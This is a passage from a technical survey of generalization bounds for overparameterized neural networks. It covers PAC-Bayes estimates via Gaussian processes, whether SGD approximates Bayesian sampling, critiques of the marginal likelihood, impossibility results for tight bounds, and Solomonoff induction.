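P(C(S)) is too small to estimate by drawing random networks and counting how many fit. For 10,000 examples and a bound of 10%, it is around e^(−1,000). Valle-Pérez and Louis instead used the fact that an infinitely wide random network behaves like a Gaussian process, meaning its outputs on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. They estimated the covariances of the outputs from random networks with the real architecture. P(C(S)) is then the probability that a Gaussian vector with these covariances has the same signs as the labels. No formula exists for this probability, so they approximated it with expectation propagation.

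They tested 19 architectures, from plain fully connected networks to ResNets, DenseNets and MobileNetV2, on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other sets of handwritten characters, EMNIST and KMNIST. They divided the classes of each dataset into two groups to make every task binary, and trained the networks to zero training error.

With 10,000 examples, the bound rose with the share of corrupted labels and correctly ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty. On a logarithmic scale, its learning curves had roughly the same slopes as those of the true error. The slopes depended mostly on the dataset, but fully connected networks had unusual slopes on MNIST and KMNIST, which the bound also predicted.

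The theory also gives an estimate of the slope from a single sample size. If the bound is C′ times the error, the exponent should be 1 − 1/C′, so a bound twice the error suggests an exponent of 0.5. Estimates from this formula and from the bound's slope both correlated well with the measured exponents. The bound's slopes were somewhat off in absolute terms, probably because of errors in expectation propagation.

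The bound also correctly ranked three versions of a convolutional network on KMNIST. Average pooling, which replaces groups of neighbouring values with their mean, gave the lowest error, followed by max pooling, which keeps the largest value, and then no pooling. Among the modern architectures, the bound and the error were clearly correlated at 15,000 examples, but the differences in error were small. Valle-Pérez and Louis could not tell whether the remaining disagreements came from the theory or from the approximations.

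Zhang and Louis tested the bound on MNIST images with shuffled pixels. Applying the same shuffle to every image does not affect a fully connected network, which treats all pixels alike, but it harms a convolutional network, which relies on neighbouring pixels. Shuffling each image independently at random destroys nearly all the useful information.

| Pixels | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound | ResNet-50: error | ResNet-50: bound |
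|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 3% | 14.2% | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| Same shuffle for all images | About 3% | 14.2% | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| Independent shuffles | 49–50% | 53.2% | 44–46% | 50.4% |

The bound changed as it should in each case, though on the easier tasks it was several times the error. The ranges for ResNet-50 come from different optimizers and stopping rules, which the bound does not take into account. Its stability under changes in training is therefore not evidence for it, since a count of the network's parameters is equally stable, as Zhang and Louis acknowledge.

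In the 2020 experiments, the bound missed an effect of batch size. It was the same for batches of 32 and 256, but the learning curve on CIFAR-10 departed from a power law with batches of 32, while with batches of 256 it was closer to one and agreed better with the bound. The Gaussian-process approximation assumes infinite width, so it can't capture the effects of width. It also can't capture feature learning, in which training changes the network's internal representations. The theorem covers only yes/no labels and zero training error.

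The calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size m, so doubling the sample makes it take eight times as long. Valle-Pérez and Louis estimated a practical limit of about 100,000 examples. Neither approximation has a limit on its error, so the published numbers are estimates of a bound and do not guarantee anything about a particular network.

### Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

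The theorem applies to networks trained by exact Bayesian sampling, which nobody does in practice. Valle-Pérez and Louis argue that SGD and similar optimizers approximate this sampling. Their main evidence is a 2020 study they wrote with Chris Mingard and Joar Skalse. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* compared the probability that SGD returns a function, over random starting weights and batches, with the function's posterior probability, and found that the two were close. The random-search experiment that Wilson cites also supports their argument.

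SGD does not have to match the posterior exactly. Suppose that SGD is at most K times as likely as the posterior to return a function from any given set. The functions that violate the bound have a posterior probability of at most γ, so SGD returns one of them with probability at most Kγ. We can compensate by dividing γ by K, which adds ln K/(m − 1) to the bound. With 10,000 examples, a K of one million adds only 0.14 percentage points, and a K of e^1,000 adds about ten. But there are so many possible functions that K could conceivably be even that large, and no analysis of SGD rules it out.

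Part of the argument is also circular. Valle-Pérez and Louis use the sampling hypothesis to explain why their bound works for SGD, and they count the bound's success as support for the hypothesis. Both lines of evidence rely on the same Gaussian-process approximations.

Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein reported contrary evidence in 2024. They used small training sets to compare networks trained with SGD to randomly drawn networks that also fit the training data. Greater width improved generalization for the SGD-trained networks, which they attributed to SGD and not to the architecture. Greater depth made generalization worse in both groups, which they attributed to the architecture. The sampling hypothesis may therefore hold for some changes to a network but not others.

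Valle-Pérez and Louis separate the question of why overparameterized networks generalize at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalizes well. They intend their theory to answer the first question, where different versions of SGD behave similarly. Zhang and Louis also accept that explaining when real networks outperform their Gaussian-process limits is one of the most important open problems.

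### Marginal likelihood as a guide to generalization

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022). The marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, before any learning, so it can rank models in the opposite order from how well they predict after learning from the data.

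This can happen because ln(1/P(C(S))) gives early and late mistakes the same weight. Suppose model A guesses at random for the first 1,000 examples and then has an error of 1%, while model B has an error of 5% from the start. After 10,000 examples, ln(1/P(C(S))) is about 1,000 × 0.69 + 9,000 × 0.01, or 780, for A and about 10,000 × 0.051, or 510, for B. B has the higher marginal likelihood and the smaller bound, although its error is five times A's final error.

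Lotfi and colleagues proposed a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the terms for the first part of the data. If we omit the terms for the first 1,000 examples, the average term is 0.010 for A and 0.051 for B, which ranks them correctly. In PAC-Bayes terms, this amounts to using the first 1,000 examples to learn the prior and the other 9,000 to compute the bound.

The marginal likelihood still has a proven connection to the true error. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) uses a PAC-Bayes theorem in which the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood controls an upper bound on the true loss. This does not answer the objection, because the better model can have the larger upper bound, as model A does.

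The power-law theorem is a better reply. If two models have power-law learning curves with the same exponent, the ratio of average past error to current error is the same for both, so the marginal likelihood ranks them correctly once the sample is large. In the 2020 experiments, most architectures had similar exponents on a given dataset. Model A is a counterexample only because its learning curve crosses B's.

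Edwin Fong and Chris Holmes proved in 2020 that the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is equivalent to a form of cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite this as support for using the marginal likelihood. But this form of cross-validation averages over training sets of every size, including very small ones, so a model that learns slowly at first is still at a disadvantage.

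## Whether a bound can be tight for every algorithm and distribution

The large ranking tests found no measure that worked in every environment. Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for overparameterized models, no formula based on the sample and the learned hypothesis can estimate the true error accurately in every case. Their theorems cover any such formula, not just the uniform convergence bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter studied.

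### Estimability

A bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution. To find out whether such bounds exist, Gastpar and colleagues ask a simpler question: can any formula estimate the true error? They call a hypothesis class H estimable to within t if there is a function g(h, S) such that

|g(A(S), S) − ε(A(S))| < t

with probability at least 1 − δ over samples. This must hold for every algorithm A with outputs in H and every distribution whose labels some function in H gets entirely right. The function g can be anything, even something no computer could calculate.

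A good estimate gives a tight bound: if g is within t of the true error, then g + t is an upper bound on the true error and exceeds it by less than 2t. Conversely, a tight bound is a good estimate. So if H is not estimable, no choice of capacity f(h, S) can make a bound uniformly tight. Restricting to noiseless labels makes this negative result stronger, because a bound that also covers noisy labels must still cover noiseless ones.

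Gastpar and colleagues also define "overparameterized" by whether there is a collection of tasks that no algorithm can learn reliably from m examples, rather than by the number of parameters. The bit-string problem with 64 labelled strings and all 2¹²⁸ possible targets meets this definition, because every algorithm has an average true error of at least 25%.

### One function from two algorithms

Suppose C(h, S) is an upper bound on the true error of any function h that fits the sample S, and assume for simplicity that the bound always holds. Suppose also that an algorithm returns a function with the smallest C among those that fit the sample. On the bit-string problem, this function's true error is about 25% for a typical target, as with any algorithm that fits the sample, so its C must be at least that large. The target also fits the sample, so its C is at least as large as that of the returned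 function.

An algorithm that always returns this target, whatever the sample, has zero true error on this task. But the bound is still at least 25%, because C depends only on the function and the sample.

This argument gives one failure for each bound, and Gastpar and colleagues use a second one to show that failures are common. One of the 2¹²⁸ targets is chosen at random and used to label 64 random strings. The sample then goes either to an algorithm that returns the target or to the unbiased learner, which returns a random function that fits the sample. In both cases, the returned function is equally likely to be any of the 2¹²⁸ functions, and the sample consists of 64 random strings with that function's labels. The inputs to g therefore have the same distribution, but the true error is zero in the first case and about 25% in the second. An estimate of 12.5% is off by about 12.5 points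 in both cases, and any other estimate is worse in one of them.

The general theorem covers any class with a large VC dimension d and a sample of m ≤ d/2 examples. The inputs are uniform over d points that the class shatters, and all 2^d labellings are equally likely. For any estimator g, at least one of these statements is true:

- When the algorithm returns the target, g is off by at least (d − m)/4d on at least half of the tasks and samples.
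- When the algorithm is a random one that fits its sample, g is off by about (d − m)/4d or more on roughly half of the tasks, samples and algorithms.

With m = d/2, this error is 1/8. It approaches 1/4 when m is much smaller than d.

The inputs can be ordinary, as in Gastpar and colleagues' example of a set of natural images, such as MNIST or CIFAR, with a sample half as large as the set. Estimation fails because the theorem assumes nothing about how the labels relate to the images.

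But the theorem gives every labelling equal weight, and real tasks may come from a tiny share of them. The code for bit-string functions described earlier gives a bound of 10% to any single-bit rule that fits the sample. This is consistent with the theorem, because the 14 single-bit rules are too few among 2¹²⁸ targets to have much effect on the average. A bound could therefore be tight on every task people care about and still fail on half of the cases the theorem counts.

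### Bounds that use a full description of the algorithm

Neither argument applies to a formula g(A, S) that also uses a full description of the algorithm. A second theorem shows that, for such formulas, there is a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how well anyone can estimate its error.

Suppose the tasks fall into two groups, and an algorithm learns the first group well, with a true error of at most a. In an overparameterized setting it cannot learn everything, so its error is at least some larger number b on many tasks in the second group. Suppose also that tasks from the two groups often produce identical samples. For such a sample, the estimate g(A, S) is the same whichever group the task came from, but the true error is at most a if it came from the first and at least b if it came from the second. The estimate must therefore be off by at least (b − a)/2 in one of the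 two cases.

Learning badly does not make an algorithm's error easier to estimate. If we reverse every yes/no answer of a good algorithm, the new algorithm predicts badly on the first group, but its error is just as hard to estimate.

The trade-off relies on the assumption about identical samples, so it applies only if the first group is rich enough to fit many samples from the second. If the first group contains the 14 single-bit rules and the second contains random functions, the chance that 64 random labels fit any of the rules is about one in 10¹⁸. A good fit is then strong evidence that the task belongs to the first group.

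### An example with eleven labels

Gastpar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with linear functions in modular arithmetic. In the smallest case with eleven labels, each input is a pair of integers (x₁, x₂) from 0 to 10, drawn uniformly, and all arithmetic is modulo 11. The functions are divided into two groups. The first contains the functions ax₂ and the second the functions x₁ + ax₂, where a is any integer from 0 to 10. The algorithm gets one example and returns a function from the first group whenever that group has a function that fits the example.

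Suppose the example is (3, 5) with the label 4. Both 3x₂ and x₁ + 9x₂ fit it, because 15 and 48 are both 4 modulo 11. The algorithm returns 3x₂. If the task came from the first group, 3x₂ is the target and the true error is zero. If the task came from the second group, the target is x₁ + 9x₂, which agrees with 3x₂ on one input in 11, so the true error is 10/11, or about 91%. Both cases are equally likely to produce this example. Any estimate of the true error from this example is therefore off by at least 45 percentage points in one of the two cases, even if it uses a complete description of the algorithm.

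The same problem arises whenever x₂ is not zero, which happens in 10 of every 11 samples. If the two groups are equally likely, any estimate is off by at least 45 points in at least 45% of cases.

For functions of d numbers with eleven possible labels, and any sample size up to d − 1, Gastpar and colleagues prove that an estimate fails more than 40% of the time. Flipping a coin to choose between 0% and 91% fails half the time. With two labels, the functions are parities, which check whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. Estimates are then off by at least 25 percentage points in at least 14% of cases, or at least 32% if the algorithm is deterministic and has at least six examples.

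Neural networks can represent parities, and some specially designed networks provably learn a suitable group of parities with SGD. The theorem therefore applies to some networks, but it does not show that networks trained on images are among them.

### Which algorithms have tight bounds

In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) fixed an algorithm and a collection of tasks. They asked whether some estimate g(S), which may be designed for that algorithm and collection, is close to the true error with high probability when the task is drawn at random from the collection.

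One of their negative results concerns an algorithm biased towards a set F, which means it returns a function from F whenever one fits the sample. Suppose F contains about 2^m functions, where m is the sample size, and any two of them agree on about half of the inputs. A wrong function in F fits all m labels with probability about 2^(−m), so on average about one wrong function fits along with the target. When exactly one does, the sample can't be used to tell which of the two is correct. Averaged over tasks, the algorithm's error is then equally likely to be zero or about 50%. By the theorem, any estimate of the error is off by about 25 percentage points or more at least 16% of the time. The bias also makes the algorithm unstable, because changing one example can change its output function on half of the inputs.

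Another theorem in the 2025 paper shows that every class with a large enough VC dimension d contains a set F that causes this kind of failure, as long as m is at most √d/10. The three-layer network from the random-label experiments has a VC dimension of at most 55 million, so the theorem would apply to training sets of at most about 740 examples, far fewer than the 50,000 used. Gastpar and colleagues list the case of sample sizes between √d and d as an open problem.

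They also prove that a tight bound exists if the algorithm's loss is stable enough when several examples are removed. To see why, suppose we leave out 1,000 examples, retrain on the rest, and count the mistakes on the ones left out. The resulting error rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the retrained model's true error, with 95% confidence. If leaving out the examples hardly changed the true error, this is also a good estimate for the original model. But this is almost the same as using a validation set, so it does little to explain generalization. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies conditions under which one kind of deep network is stable.

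The boundary between the positive and negative results depends on how uncertain the true error remains once we know the sample. Draw a task at random and then a sample S from it. Several tasks may be consistent with S, and the algorithm's true error may differ between them. For any estimate g(S), the average squared error satisfies

E[ (g(S) − ε(A(S)))² ] ≥ E[ Var( ε(A(S)) | S ) ],

with equality when g(S) is the average true error given S. If this conditional variance is small, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the average is a good estimate. Conversely, an estimate within t with probability 1 − δ is possible only if the variance is at most t² + δ. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lₚ Correlation Vα* (2026) summarizes the 2025 result in this way: an algorithm has tight bounds if and only if the conditional variance is small.

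The standard deviation of the true error given an ambiguous sample is 45 points in the eleven-label example, but about 3 points for the unbiased learner on bit strings when all targets are equally likely. So a tight bound exists for the unbiased learner, which does no better than chance on new strings. A tight bound also exists for any algorithm that is accurate on every task in the collection, because its true error is always close to an estimate of zero. But in both cases, making the estimate requires knowing which tasks are possible.

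The variance criterion nearly restates the question, and we can't calculate the variance without knowing the collection of tasks. In their presentation of the paper, Gastpar and colleagues still list it as an open question whether a single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound.

### What the theorems mean for published bounds

In 2023, Gastpar and colleagues recommended that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterized models should state where they expect it to be tight. The person proposing it can either name the distributions or make an assumption about the algorithm that prevents it from learning any group of tasks that would trigger the trade-off.

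Dziugaite and Roy's theorem holds for every distribution, but their 16.1% bound for MNIST is small only because training finds a flat minimum close to the starting weights. Gastpar and colleagues point out that this is an assumption about SGD, the network and the data together, and that it is not obviously true for other tasks.

*PAC-Chernoff Bounds* (2023) gives a bound whose capacity measure depends on the data distribution. For a finite hypothesis class, the bound is tight for any algorithm that fits its training data, even in overparameterized models. But evaluating the bound requires knowing the distribution, and anyone who knew it exactly could calculate the true error directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining generalization than for certifying a model.

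Gastpar and colleagues raise several objections to their own interpretation, including that uniform tightness may not matter because we can check whether a bound is tight for the network we care about. This is a good objection if the aim is to certify one network. A valid bound of 16% guarantees an error of at most 16%, however loose the same formula is elsewhere, and its value alone shows that it is non-vacuous. But to tell whether it is tight, we need another estimate of the true error, usually from held-out data, and that estimate would already certify the network. The objection is weaker if the aim is to explain generalization, because the explanation has to include the conditions that make the bound small.

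People also disagree about which bounds the theorems cover. Some may reject the definition of an overparameterized setting, or deny that a particular bound is independent of the algorithm and the distribution. Gastpar and colleagues defend their broad reading with the example of a linear classifier. The inputs are spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, and the algorithm returns the correct boundary whenever it fits the sample, so its true error is zero. But most points on such a sphere lie close to any boundary through the centre, so the margins are tiny. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the linear margin bound given earlier is above 100% for every choice of γ.

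The example shows that a margin bound can be very loose for an algorithm that never errs, but not how often this happens in practice, where training methods are not biased in advance towards the correct answer.

### Overfitting, underfitting and No Free Lunch

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that generalization theory can guarantee against overfitting or against underfitting, but not both. A small hypothesis class prevents overfitting, but it may contain no function that fits the data. If the class instead includes all functions and the learner has a soft preference for some of them, it can always fit the data, but it may overfit if the preference does not suit the task.

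The bit-string problem shows both failures. For the class of 14 single-bit rules, the finite-class bound is 8.8% for a rule that fits the sample. But if the target is a random function, the best rule typically gets about 40% of the sample wrong. With the description-length code, some function always fits the sample, but the bound is 144% unless a single-bit rule fits. We can still calculate either bound after training to see whether it is small. No Free Lunch only rules out guaranteeing a small bound before seeing any data and without assumptions about the task.

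Past experience does not remove the need for an assumption. Suppose we have completely solved many earlier problems and want to know which functions to expect in the next one. The earlier problems are the training examples and the next problem is the unseen input, so No Free Lunch applies again. Every function that could come next appears in the same number of possible problem sequences consistent with our experience. The same is true of natural selection in a simple model where creatures survive if they compute the right answer. If the initial population contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on the next input.

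Standard measures of capacity do not supply the missing assumption either. For any class of yes/no functions and any fixed yes/no function f, we can reverse every hypothesis's output on the inputs where f outputs yes. This pairs each old labelling with exactly one new one, so the class shatters the same sets and its VC dimension is unchanged. If f is complicated, the reversal turns simple hypotheses into complicated ones without changing the VC dimension.

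Rademacher complexity is unchanged for a similar reason, and so is the KL divergence if we transform the prior and the posterior in the same way. Ebtekar and colleagues show that norm bounds seem to favour small weights because of how they are usually proved. For linear models, adding the same vector to every weight vector in the class does not change the Rademacher complexity, so it depends on the radius of the set of weights and not on the set's distance from zero.

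### Universal induction as a remedy

Ebtekar and colleagues propose taking the missing assumption from Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It predicts a sequence of bits by averaging the predictions of all possible programs, weighting a program of length ℓ by about 2^(−ℓ). They measure performance by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to each bit that occurs. If program i has weight wᵢ, the average assigns any sequence at least wᵢ times the probability that program i assigns it. The average's total loss therefore exceeds program i's by at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits, a quantity that also appears in the weighted union bound.

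Program length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let programs read all the information already available to the person making the prediction, such as a snapshot of the web. A short program can then download a large library or a trained model. They prove that a rival predictor can do better by at most the amount of extra information its code contains about the data, plus a constant, and that no short program can reliably create such information. A rival whose code already included the answers could do much better, but writing that code would require knowing the answers.

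This guarantee is relative to other predictors, and Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the method may still predict badly. The guarantee is also weak for short sequences. Compared with a predictor whose program takes 1,000 bits, the method's extra loss is at most about 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. Over 1,000 predictions, the extra loss could be one bit per prediction, which is the entire loss of a predictor that always predicts 50%.

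Two further limits make the result hard to use as a generalization bound. First, no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, or even approximate it well. Second, the guarantee fails if we count mistakes instead of measuring log loss. For any method that predicts each bit as 0 or 1, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the prediction. On that sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues think that such sequences are unnatural and that a modified guarantee may be possible, but they leave this to future work.

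They also suggest that modern neural networks roughly approximate universal induction. Their evidence, which they call preliminary, includes a proof that wide networks with random weights favour functions that much narrower networks can compute. They say it is not yet known whether this bias extends to short programs in general or what it means for practical training methods.

The underlying idea is also disputed. Marcus Hutter, one of the 2026 paper's three authors, and Samuel Rathmanner had earlier advocated Solomonoff induction as a "gold standard". The paper names Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Sven Neth and Tom Sterkenburg as critics of that view. A major difficulty is that any set of prior weights amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, so preferring simplicity excludes nothing until we choose the language.

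Ebtekar and colleagues reply that if the available information includes every language we know, the choice of reference computer affects only the constants. Those constants can still dominate on short sequences. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a universal prior can have any distribution over sequences of a given length. The reply therefore works only for a reference computer that keeps the constants small, which we have to choose before seeing any data.
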